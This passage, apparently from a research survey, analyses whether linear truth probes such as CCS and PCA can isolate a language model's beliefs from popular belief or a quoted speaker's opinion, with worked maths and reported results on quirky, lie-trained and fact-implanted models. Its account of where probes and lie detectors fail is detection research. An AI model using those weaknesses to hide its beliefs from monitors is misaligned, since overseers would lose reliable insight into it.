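These experiments are good evidence that middle-layer probes can often avoid picking up what the model will answer in place of the truth. They are weaker evidence about the human simulator, because Bob's errors follow simple rules and nothing in the training of these models rewards them for working out what a human evaluator would believe. If a more capable model did compute this, a probe might be much more likely to mistake it for the truth.

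The quirky models also leave the question of belief open. A probe fitted with correct labels on Bob's prompts did nearly as well as one fitted on Alice's, so training had not removed the information, but a model can contain the correct answer without believing it. Cooney surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something or answer falsely, and found only limited evidence in most of them that the models believed something other than what they answered. A trained model might have come to believe the false answer, or learned to give it as a reflex. The detectors that did much worse on Cooney's own models than on prompted lying (median balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65, against 0.81 to 0.85) tested for lying. Their results do not contradict those of Mallen and colleagues, who looked for the correct answer.

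Cooney also identifies a circularity in any such test, since a researcher needs some way to detect a model's belief before proving that it is the opposite of what the model writes. The test cases therefore leave out the beliefs that are hardest to find. For some purposes, however, belief may not matter. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or human judges, as long as it makes different mistakes.

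## How much ambiguity remains when the probe is linear

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no labelling of the questions can reach the lowest CCS loss, but their proof lets the probe be any function. The number of contrast pairs relative to the number of dimensions in an activation mainly determines how many of those labellings a linear probe can express.

### With few pairs, almost every labelling fits

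Take N contrast pairs whose activations have d numbers each. Write xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ for the normalised activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts of question i, and pick any labelling of the questions that uses both answers. The aim is to find weights θ with

θ·xᵢ⁺ = aᵢ and θ·xᵢ⁻ = −aᵢ

where aᵢ is positive if the labelling answers "Yes" to question i and negative if it answers "No". With the constant b set to 0, such a probe outputs σ(aᵢ) and 1 − σ(aᵢ), so its consistency loss is exactly zero and its answers are those of the labelling. Multiplying θ by a large number then pushes every output towards 0 or 1, which brings the confidence loss as close to zero as one likes.

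These are 2N linear equations for the d unknown weights, but two of them are redundant. Normalisation makes the "Yes" activations add up to zero, so the numbers aᵢ must add up to zero as well, and once N − 1 of the "Yes" equations hold, the last one follows. The same is true of the "No" half. If the remaining activations are in general position, meaning that no accidental linear relation ties them together, a solution exists whenever

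2N − 2 ≤ d

The condition that the aᵢ add up to zero can be met for every labelling except all "Yes" and all "No". Those two fail because numbers with the same sign cannot add up to zero. For three questions labelled "Yes" and one labelled "No", the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 work, and making θ five times as large brings the average CCS loss below 0.0001.

Activations in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 dimensions, so the argument applies to up to 2,049 pairs. With 2,049 pairs, 2²⁰⁴⁹ − 2 labellings have a linear probe with a loss near zero. For activations with 1,024 dimensions, the limit is 513 pairs. CCS often uses only hundreds of questions, so on a single dataset the restriction to linear probes may rule out almost no labellings.

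Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, saw the overfitting that this predicts. On new questions, the CCS loss was sometimes higher than 0.20, the loss a probe gets by always answering 0.4. The probes often confidently judged both halves of a pair true, or both false. Their accuracy was still high, so a low loss cannot explain it. Removing a small penalty on large weights made the loss on new questions much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS without that penalty, which may explain some of the variation between their seeds.

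### With many pairs, only real features survive

Once 2N − 2 exceeds d, the equations outnumber the unknowns and most labellings no longer have an exact solution. They do not all disappear at once, however, because a near-zero loss requires only that the two halves of each pair fall on opposite sides of the probe's boundary. For activations drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the share of labellings that a linear probe can still fit equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in 2N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For d = 4,096 this gives, roughly:

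| Contrast pairs | Share of labellings that fit | Labellings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,049 | All but two | 2ᴺ − 2 |
| 4,096 | Half | 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ |
| 8,192 | 1 in 2³¹⁰⁰ | 2⁵¹⁰⁰ |
| 18,600 | 1 in 2¹⁸⁶⁰⁰ | About 1 |

With more than about 4.5 pairs per dimension, no labelling of random activations should give a linear probe a near-zero loss. If a probe still reaches a near-zero loss, the activations must contain a feature that flips within every pair. Real activations are not random, and if they vary mostly along a few hundred directions, the thresholds fall accordingly. A large dataset therefore rules out arbitrary labellings, but not those that match another feature the language model represents.

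These surviving features all track whether the final word *matches* some property of the question, which flips between the two halves of a pair. A property of the question alone is the same in both halves, and normalisation removes the effect of the final word alone. Truth is a feature of this kind, since the "Yes" text is true when the right answer is yes. So is agreement with Alice's stated opinion, or the pairing of "positive" with Banana. This combination of two yes/no features is called an exclusive or (XOR), and a linear probe can read it only if the network has already computed it.

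Language models may compute many accidental rivals to the intended feature. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes experiments on LLaMA-2-13B in which linear probes could read the XOR of unrelated features, such as which name precedes a statement and whether it contains "not". The evidence is mixed. A participant in the post's discussion tried a similar test on another model and got over 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR, which is what a probe for "at least one of the two" would score. The original datasets had about 3,000 statements for 5,120-dimensional activations, and the post's author accepted that the small samples had distorted some results. The discussion also includes an argument that activations should vary less along XOR directions than along the features the model uses directly. If that is right, a method that favours high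 variance will ignore most of these rivals, though it may not ignore the important ones.

### Why variance decides

CCS favours high variance, and Schouten and Bloem explain why. The confidence loss is small only when |θ·x| is large, and if the length of θ is limited, this requires θ to point along directions in which the activations vary widely. In their tests, probes trained on the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance. Probes trained on the consistency loss alone had almost no component along the main directions of variation.

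The consistency loss has the opposite weakness, because it is also small wherever nothing much happens. Compare two directions for one contrast pair:

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| θ·x⁺ | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| θ·x⁻ | −2.8 | 0.02 |
| Consistency loss | 0.00010 | 0.00006 |
| Squared sum ÷ sum of squares | 0.002 | 1.8 |

Direction A clearly separates the halves and direction B puts both on the same side, yet B has the lower consistency loss. Schouten and Bloem argue that *relative* consistency is what matters, meaning that the sum of the two projections is small compared with the projections themselves. The last row measures this, with 0 for projections that are exactly opposite and 2 for projections that are equal.

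### CCS as an eigenproblem

Relative consistency leads to a formula that needs no gradient descent. Write aᵢ = θ·xᵢ⁺ and bᵢ = θ·xᵢ⁻ for a θ of length 1. The total variation along θ is Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²). A good direction should lose as much of it as possible when the two halves are added, and gain as much as possible when one half is subtracted from the other. Both quantities turn out to be the same:

Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) − Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ)² = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² − Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) = −2Σaᵢbᵢ

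This score is large when the halves fall far out on opposite sides. If the matrices X⁺ and X⁻ hold the activations as rows, the score equals θᵀMθ with

M = −(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)

The score is highest at the top eigenvector of M. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks (or reverses), and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which here is also the score. One computation therefore gives the best direction, the best direction at right angles to it, and so on, with a score for each. It doesn't use a random starting point, so there are no seeds to vary.

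Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing by the total variation instead of subtracting it. The ratio alone could not distinguish between labellings when pairs are few because, by the counting argument, nearly any labelling can bring it to 0. Subtraction keeps the amount of variance in the score, so the score can still rank the labellings.

They compared these methods on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, reading the activation at the answer word. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of their nine datasets. For CCS it shows the mean and standard deviation over 30 seeds.

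| Dataset | CCS | Eigenproblem | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Locations of cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 | 94 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 | 87 |
| SNLI (how two sentences relate) | 71 ± 14 | 82 | 77 |
| COPA (the likelier cause or effect) | 59 ± 6 | 53 | 54 |
| RTE (whether a sentence follows) | 54 ± 6 | 50 | 49 |

The eigenproblem matches CCS where CCS is stable. It does not fix the datasets where CCS does badly, but its eigenvalues help diagnose the problem. On the Amazon reviews, the top eigenvalue is clearly larger than the rest. On COPA two stand out, and on SNLI the values decline gradually. This is the evidence for the view that the unreliable datasets fail to isolate a single feature.

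The COPA results support this best. The prompt gives an event, such as a host serving dinner, and two possible effects, such as that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The top eigenvector gave high values to the unpleasant option and low values to the pleasant one, regardless of which answer was sensible. The second eigenvector picked the sensible answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs (68%). But Schouten and Bloem needed labels to discover that the second direction was related to truth.

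### Tied eigenvalues and a plane of directions

Suppose two features, truth t and sentiment s, flip within every pair. Each is 1 or −1, balanced, and independent of the other. Let the "Yes" activation be (t, s) and the "No" activation be (−t, −s). Both eigenvalues are then equal, and every direction (cos α, sin α) has the same score because cos²α + sin²α = 1. This is the linear counterpart of rotating a Gaussian cloud, since the score uses only variances and covariances, which rotation does not change here.

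The answers do change. The table gives the score per pair for a θ of length 1 and the CCS loss for a θ of length 3.

| α | "Yes" projection (length 1) | Score | CCS loss | Answers follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | t | 2 | 0.002 | truth |
| 30° | 0.87t + 0.50s | 2 | 0.031 | truth |
| 45° | 0.71t + 0.71s | 2 | 0.125 | neither (0 on half the pairs) |
| 60° | 0.50t + 0.87s | 2 | 0.031 | sentiment |
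| 90° | s | 2 | 0.002 | sentiment |

The CCS loss removes most of the ambiguity because it penalises projections near 0. It leaves two equally good minima, one for truth and one for sentiment, with a barrier between them, so the random starting point would decide which one training reaches. This may be why many of Farquhar and colleagues' results split into two groups of seeds, although they did not test this explanation. If the features were Gaussian instead of two-valued, the CCS loss would also be the same in every direction in the plane.

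Exact ties between eigenvalues are unlikely in real data, but near-ties have a similar effect. If the eigenvalue for sentiment is 1% larger than the one for truth, the top direction is sentiment, and a slightly different sample of questions could reverse the order.

### CCS and PCA find much the same thing

Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's observation that, in the original CCS experiments, PCA on the differences within pairs was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. They then compared the two methods' answers and found that, in every case they examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency condition does little, and that results for current methods may carry over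 to future ones.

The agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Two methods that both find truth, and both fail on the same hard questions, would also agree more than chance. PCA doesn't ignore consistency either, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest it does. The quantity it maximises is

Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² = Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) − 2Σaᵢbᵢ

The first term rewards large projections, as the confidence loss does, and the second rewards opposite ones, as the consistency loss does. The eigenproblem keeps only the second term. Fry et al. (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, had already found that a different loss, built from the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its halves, gives weights very similar to those of CCS when its parameter is set to one particular value. The results of all these methods seem to depend mostly on the contrast pairs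 and the variance of the activations.

The extra term in PCA can matter. When Schouten and Bloem read the activation at the full stop after the answer, PCA's first direction scored 51% on the statements about cities, and the eigenproblem scored 99%. PCA's second direction captured the truth and scored 97%.

### Would an intervention break the tie?

If two directions fit the activations equally well, a researcher could add each to the activations and see which one changes the model's answers. This is called steering, and the added direction is a steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it has an identifiability problem of its own. For a small step of size α, the model's output scores for the next token change by approximately

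α · J(x) · v

where v is the steering vector and the matrix J(x) records how strongly each score responds to each coordinate of the activation for prompt x. If J(x)v₀ = 0 for some v₀, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The algebra is correct, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. J(x) changes with the prompt, so v₀ would have to meet the condition for every prompt at once. The vocabulary is also far larger than the activation, so J(x) may have no such v₀, only directions with weak effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of inert directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, but that variation can span at most 200 of the 4,096 dimensions. They concede that they have not shown that the directions they count as inert are the ones J(x) maps to zero.

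They tested five traits, including truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with 50 pairs of prompts to build each vector and 100 prompts to test it. Adding a random vector of length 1, at right angles to the steering vector, changed the classifier scores of the output by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. But with 100 independent outputs each, two identical treatments would differ by about 0.11 by chance, so the test could not detect a modest effect. In another test, on the prompts used for extraction, the difference for truthfulness was about 0.7, which they attribute to noise in the classifier.

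Their direct measurements of the output scores also count against strict equivalence. When the added random vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved Qwen's scores on the truthfulness trait by 118, compared with 113 for steering. The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that a change in behaviour is poor evidence that a steering vector is *the* direction for a concept.

Schouten and Bloem describe a second difficulty for interventions. The direction that reads a feature can differ from the direction that changes it. Suppose truth moves activations along (1, 0) and sentiment along (1, 1). A probe that ignores sentiment must have weights proportional to (1, −1), but adding (1, −1) to an activation adds two units of truth and removes one of sentiment. Steering with the probe's weights would therefore change sentiment too, and using (1, 0) as a probe would give readings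 that vary with sentiment. Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem cannot separate the reading direction from the changing direction, because both versions of it give the same answer for each.

Even a clean intervention would only identify the feature that drives the model's answers, and if the model is playing a character, that feature may be the character's opinion. Steering can therefore help show that a feature matters to the model, but it can't establish which of two features represents truth.

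### Counting answers instead of directions

The number of tied directions overstates the problem if they all give the same answers. Roger fitted CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new θ to be orthogonal to all earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, it went from 92% to 91% after Roger excluded the first direction. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information.

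But perpendicular directions can read the same feature. If truth moves activations along (1, 1) and the noise is small, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are accurate probes. Two probes that are each right on 90% of questions must agree on at least 80% of them. Roger's own result suggests this too, since removing the single direction between the average true text and the average false text reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance. A CCS co-author replied that the interesting number is how many *functionally* different directions there are, and that 20 probes that sort statements in roughly the same way would be equivalent for practical purposes.

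That number would go a long way towards settling the dispute over linear probes. To measure it, a researcher would need:

1. Contrast pairs from many topics and prompt wordings, at least 4.5 for every dimension along which the activations vary.
2. All the directions whose eigenvalue or CCS loss on new pairs is close to the best.
3. The number of substantially different sets of answers that these directions give, whatever the angles between them.
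4. Correct labels for a sample of the questions on which they differ.

A single set of answers would mean that linearity and ordinary data had removed the harmful ambiguity, at least for questions of that kind. Several sets would show how much outside information is still needed. The labels in step 4 guard against aliasing, and Jayabahu also asks for controls, such as a fixed probe, that distinguish a change in the probe from a change in the activations.

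Other controls take less work. Roger found that linear probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the usual scoring keeps the better of the two signs, so 50% is the wrong baseline. Canavan and colleagues include a random probe for comparison. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, replaced the word "not" with a meaningless marker such as "ttt" in pairs of harmful and safe statements. This worsened consistency scores only in models that had separated the two kinds of statement well. They studied harmfulness, but the same substitution could test whether a supposed truth direction responds to negation or only to an extra word.

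## Which identifiability conditions truth probing could meet

A linear probe and a large, varied dataset may leave only a few features that could be truth, but choosing among them requires something else. The theorems on side information could help if language-model data met their conditions. Side information is plentiful, since researchers can easily vary the data source, the topic, the prompt and even the model, but it helps only if some of it shifts truth separately from the features that usually accompany it. The table pairs each condition with its closest counterpart in truth probing.

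| Condition | Nearest counterpart | How well it is met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that change truth without its rivals | Contrast pairs | Poorly, since truth and its rivals flip together | CCS followed Alice's opinion in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues |
| Settings that shift truth separately | Data source | Only where popular belief is often wrong | Truth probes carry over between sources, but mainly sources of simple facts |
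| Same | Topic | Poorly | Some models seem to encode truth differently by topic |
| Same | Prompt | Well enough to separate a speaker's opinion, but not popular belief | Role-play barely moved the truth scores that Sturgeon and colleagues measured |
| Same | Training checkpoint | Partly, but the mixing function changes too | Training on false documents can change what truth probes read |
| A second view with its own errors | A second model | Unclear | Tests on fine-tuned copies of one model |
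| Independent factors | Truth and popular belief in ordinary text | Poorly | Labelled probes deteriorate when concepts correlate strongly |
| Invertible mixing | Features packed into an activation | Not for all features, perhaps for the few that vary in a dataset | Good recovery on small constructed datasets |
| Datasets filtered by the wanted concept | Collections of true and false statements | Well, but the filter does the work of labels | Rajendran and colleagues used pairs of true and false answers |

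### What contrast pairs isolate

Contrast pairs resemble the paired observations in the theorems on weak supervision. Changing the ending from "Yes" to "No" keeps the question the same but reverses whether the answer is true, whether most people would accept it, and whether a speaker quoted in the prompt would endorse it. The pairing therefore can't separate truth, popular belief and the speaker's endorsement from one another.

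Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give a condition under which pairs can split such a block. They train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two activations in each pair. The pairs may differ in several unknown concepts, and the method looks for the description of the differences that needs the fewest concept changes per pair. If concepts combine linearly in the activations, this description recovers them up to order and scale, provided that, for every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged collectively change all the others.

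Contrast pairs don't meet this condition because truth changes within every pair. A researcher could fix this by adding pairs such as "Bats are blind" and "Bats are made of glass". Both statements are false, but only the first is commonly believed, so popular belief changes within the pair while truth stays the same. To build such a pair, the researcher has to know that both statements are false.

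Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, remove part of the block without labels. They average the two activations in each pair, cluster the averages, and normalise each cluster separately. Suppose Alice calls the review positive in half the prompts and negative in the other half. Let a feature be 1 when the last word agrees with Alice and −1 when it doesn't. Over all the texts that end in "positive", the feature averages 0, so ordinary normalisation does not affect it. In the cluster where Alice said "positive", it is 1 for every text that ends in "positive", so subtracting their average removes it. The correct sentiment varies within both clusters, so it remains.

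On Mistral-7B this raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.56 to 0.77 when the prompt contained Alice's opinion, and from 0.53 to 0.77 when it ended in a random word. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.85 and 0.94, respectively. PCA barely improved on the prompts with Alice's opinion (0.68 to 0.69). Laurito and colleagues also found the distractions weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and on three models they could not reproduce the experiment in which Alice is an anti-capitalist.

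The remedy works because the prompt states Alice's opinion, so that opinion shows up in the average of the two halves. Prompts don't usually state what most people believe. If the averages contained the popular answer, they would probably contain the right answer too, and clustering could then erase truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the averages containing no such information.

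A researcher could use labelled pairs like the two statements about bats to test directly whether a probe separates truth from the rest of the block. After fitting the probe on contrast pairs, the researcher would measure how much its output changes when only popular belief changes.

### Truth, popular belief and a speaker's opinion

Suppose each prompt contains a yes/no question and a speaker's opinion on it, and the model's activations encode the right answer, the answer most people would give, and the speaker's answer. When the right answer is "Yes", there are four kinds of prompt, because most people and the speaker can each answer "Yes" or "No".

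| Kind | Question | Right answer | Popular answer | Speaker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Can bats see? | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Can bats see? | Yes | No | No |

Two candidates are tied on a dataset if they always give the same answer. They are also tied if they always give opposite answers, because an unsupervised probe does not determine its own sign. Different datasets break different ties:

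| Dataset | Kinds of question | Still tied |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts from an encyclopaedia | 1 | All three |
| Simple facts on another topic | 1 | All three |
| Simple facts with a random opinion added | 1 and 2 | Truth and popular belief |
| Forum posts that repeat misconceptions | 4 | All three |
| Misconceptions with a random opinion added | 3 and 4 | Truth and popular belief |
| Simple facts and misconceptions with a random opinion added | 1 to 4 | None |

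Adding random opinions to the dataset is enough to separate the speaker's opinion from truth, and it doesn't require knowing any of the answers. To separate popular belief from truth, the dataset must mix questions that people get right with questions that they get wrong. Misconceptions alone don't help, because popular belief is then always the opposite of the truth.

To build the last dataset, a researcher must know that people are wrong about bats, and so must already know the answer. A random sample of questions is a poor substitute. If popular belief is right 95% of the time, a probe for popular belief is also 95% accurate as a truth probe. A sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 50 on which popular belief and truth differ, but the researcher wouldn't know which ones.

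Existing datasets of misconceptions came from people who knew the answers. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions whose wrong answers are frequent in training data, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for factual errors. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) compared four language models with earlier results on people. People believed 63% and 51% of the myths in the two sets of human results, while the models' rates were 8% to 24% under a neutral prompt. Data like these would separate a model's own information from popular belief quite well, but psychologists first had to establish which claims were myths.

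Filtering questions can also make two properties coincide in a dataset. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The study samples five answers per question and discards questions on which the assistant disagrees with the truth. This filter makes sense for testing lie detectors, but default belief and truth are identical on the remaining questions.

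Researchers can partly avoid the need for answers by using questions on which people have no opinion, where popular belief should barely vary while truth still does. To choose such questions, they only need to know that people do not know the answers. But language models learn mostly from human text, so they may be unable to answer these questions either. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) fitted a single axis to pairs of true and false statements. The gap between this axis and a full linear probe widened as the share of facts that the model could not produce increased. If truth and popular belief both fade on obscure questions, they change together, a case that the theorems exclude. Large sums are a better choice, because a model may be able to compute them even though nobody has an opinion on them. The researcher can compute the answers too, so the hope is that a direction found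 on sums also works elsewhere.

### Data sources, topics and prompts

The auxiliary-variable theorems also require the mixing function to be the same in all settings, so they apply to truth probing only if the model encodes truth in the same way across sources, topics and prompts.

There is fairly good evidence that what truth probes detect is encoded similarly across sources. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with a classifier that saw only the wording of the statements. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier scored 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97 on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The probes must therefore have used more than surface wording. But popular belief is usually right about which number is larger and what a Spanish word means, so success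 on both sources is not evidence against the probes detecting popular belief.

Evidence is mixed on whether models encode truth uniformly across topics. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak test, but the trend suggests that more capable models encode truth more uniformly. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not creating the direction themselves. Even if the encoding is uniform, changing the topic does little to separate truth from popular belief unless popular belief is wrong more often on one topic than on another.

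Prompts are the best tool for separating truth from a speaker's opinion. If the same statement appears under two personas, its truth stays fixed while the persona's endorsement may change. A feature that keeps its value across personas therefore cannot be endorsement, though it can still be popular belief. Sturgeon and colleagues provide evidence that a model can encode endorsement separately. They fitted a second probe to separate false statements a historical figure would have believed from those the figure would have rejected. This probe was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe, with a cosine of −0.003. Sorting the statements required knowing both today's facts and the figure's beliefs.

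Prompts can also change the encoding itself. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that telling a model to judge correctness significantly changed the geometry of the learned truth directions. Sturgeon and colleagues applied a probe fitted on plain text to statements in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

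To test a proposed auxiliary variable, a researcher would train a probe on labelled data in each setting and apply it in the others. A small loss of accuracy would suggest that the settings share an encoding. The researcher would then measure the spread of the readings for truth, popular belief and the speaker's opinion in each setting. If the spread of all three changed by the same factor from one setting to another, comparing the settings would not separate them.

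### Checkpoints and second models

Training changes what a model has learned but not the facts of the world. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) tracked these changes in a one-layer model trained on sequences that contained two subjects and their attributes. In some sequences both attributes were correct, and in the others both were random, so the correctness of the first attribute helped predict the second. The model learned the associations between subjects and correct attributes first, and a linear encoding of truth emerged in phases. In this setup, the truth of a statement was the same as the reliability of its sequence, so comparing checkpoints could not have separated the two.

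Researchers can also change a model's information deliberately. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in language models, either through the prompt or by training on synthetic documents. Under both methods, truth-probe readings on multiple-choice questions then strongly favoured the false facts. Telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs weakened the effect more for prompted facts than for trained ones. Comparing a model before and after training should therefore help to separate what it holds to be true from what is true.

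But documents that assert a claim also make it look widely believed. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on an invented claim, one with documents that assert it and the other with documents that describe it as a popular myth. Activation along a direction that tracks the model's own view should differ between the two copies, while activation along a direction that tracks popular belief should rise in both. The researcher would have to control the documents but wouldn't need to know which claims about the world are true.

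Different checkpoints of a model don't meet the requirement of a single mixing function, because the network's weights are part of that function. In the experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, the truth direction stayed almost the same after light persona training (cosine of about 0.97) but rotated after training that produced emergent misalignment (about 0.58). Checkpoints fit the multi-view theorems better, because those allow each view its own mixing function, but they also require noise that disturbs each factor separately.

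A second model would be the most natural extra view. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. On 200 new statements, its AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. This is good evidence that the direction is stable, but models that share most of their weights will also share most of their errors, and if they shared all of them, the second view would add nothing.

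Independently trained models would be more informative, but they may still have learned the same misconceptions from the same websites. Their errors about truth would then lean towards popular belief, so the noise would not be separate. A researcher could check this on labelled questions by recording where each model's readings for truth and popular belief are wrong, then testing whether errors in one reading predict errors in the other.

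### Correlated concepts

The auxiliary-variable theorems assume that the factors are independent within each setting of the auxiliary variable, but truth, popular belief and speakers' opinions are not independent in ordinary text. For two balanced yes/no features, the correlation is twice the share of cases where they agree, minus 1, so 75% agreement gives a correlation of 0.5 and 95% agreement gives 0.9.

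In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much correlation between concepts it takes to degrade labelled probes and several types of sparse autoencoder. They generated about 382,000 training sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and varied how often pairs of concept values occurred together. In some versions, for example, most of the positive sentences were about science. On Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the probes deteriorated only once the correlation exceeded about 0.5. If the same threshold applied to truth, truth probes would start to deteriorate once popular belief was right more than 75% of the time, which is probably the case in most collections of simple facts. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the study used simpler concepts in short artificial sentences.

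The autoencoders that Joshi and colleagues designed kept steady scores in this test even at a correlation of 1.0. Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts this, but that seems inconsistent with the theory's condition, because two concepts that always change together violate it. Mueller and colleagues also note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without assumptions.

The same kind of failure is easy to work out for truth. Let t be 1 or −1 depending on whether the right answer is "Yes", and let b be the same for the popular answer. Suppose popular belief is right on 95% of the questions in one source and on 10% in another, and that both sources are balanced. The variances of t and b are then 1 in both sources, and only the covariance changes, from 0.9 to −0.8. A method that compares the two sources and assumes independent factors will look for features that are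 uncorrelated in both:

| Feature | Variance in the first source | Variance in the second source |
|---|---|---|
| t + b | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| t − b | 0.2 | 3.6 |

If t is truth and b is popular belief, the feature t + b is ±2 on questions that people get right and 0 on misconceptions, and t − b is the reverse. These two features are uncorrelated in both sources and their variances change in opposite directions, so the method would return them instead of truth and popular belief.

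Searching for sparse changes would lead to the same mistake. Switching the answer from "Yes" to "No" reverses both t and b, but it changes only one of t + b and t − b, because the other is 0, so the sum and the difference give the sparser description. Joshi and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the size of each change to vary continuously, a condition yes/no features do not meet. They mention a weaker technical condition that would also suffice. Their theorem allows correlated concepts, as does the theorem of Rajendran and colleagues for filtered data.

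To test whether the correlation between truth and popular belief matters for a probe, a researcher could label a sample for both, drop questions until the two are uncorrelated, and refit the probe. If its answers barely change, the correlation did little harm.

### More features than dimensions

The theorems require each combination of features to have its own activation, which is impossible in a model with more features than dimensions. Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the differences between paired activations. Features that stay constant within a pair cancel out, so the requirement applies only to the concepts that vary. If a dataset varies 50 concepts and the activations have 4,096 dimensions, the map from changes in concepts to changes in activations can be invertible.

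This depends on the pairs. Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing arbitrary texts, such as two sentences from Wikipedia articles, but these pairs may differ in hundreds of ways. The two texts in a contrast pair differ in very few ways, which is the main advantage of contrast pairs, but those differences always occur together. The theory also requires the researcher to know how many concepts vary. Joshi and colleagues did not know this number in their language model experiments, so they gave the autoencoder as many features as the activation has dimensions. In tests with more features than the true number of concepts, the match with known concepts fell substantially.

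All of this assumes that concepts add up linearly in activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this hypothesis doesn't guarantee identifiability. A researcher could test whether truth is identifiable by measuring how activations shift when truth, popular belief, endorsement and other labelled concepts change one at a time. If the shift for truth is a weighted sum of the others, no linear method can isolate truth. Truth and endorsement have nearly perpendicular directions, which is a good sign.

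Recovering one concept instead of all of them requires even weaker conditions. For truth, one of the two filtered datasets in the theorem of Rajendran and colleagues could hold mostly true statements and the other mostly false ones. The theorem allows a noisy filter, so a researcher could use sources of different reliability, such as a specialist handbook and a conspiracy forum, without checking each statement.

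But sources differ in more than truth. The theorem requires that for any two concepts, some dataset is filtered by one but not the other. Separating truth from formal style would take, for example, a collection of formal pseudoscience, and separating truth from popular belief would take a source that is reliable on matters where the public is wrong. The handbook might qualify, but choosing it means trusting its writers to supply many labels at once with little effort. It would also not separate truth from what specialists accept. Comparing the handbook with later corrections to it would show whether a probe tracks more than the writers' opinion.

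### Attempts on text

Few researchers have applied identifiable methods to text, and most attempts needed labels at some stage. Joshi and colleagues tested their method on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the correlation between the known concepts and their best-matching learned features, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Autoencoder on differences | Large standard autoencoder | Linear probe with labels |
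|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, constructed | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The new method had a clear lead on the datasets where Joshi and colleagues had constructed the correlation, but a much smaller one on most of the real datasets. On TruthfulQA it nearly matched the labelled probe. But the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are mostly popular ones, so a feature that tracks how unpopular an answer is could score as well as one that tracks truth.

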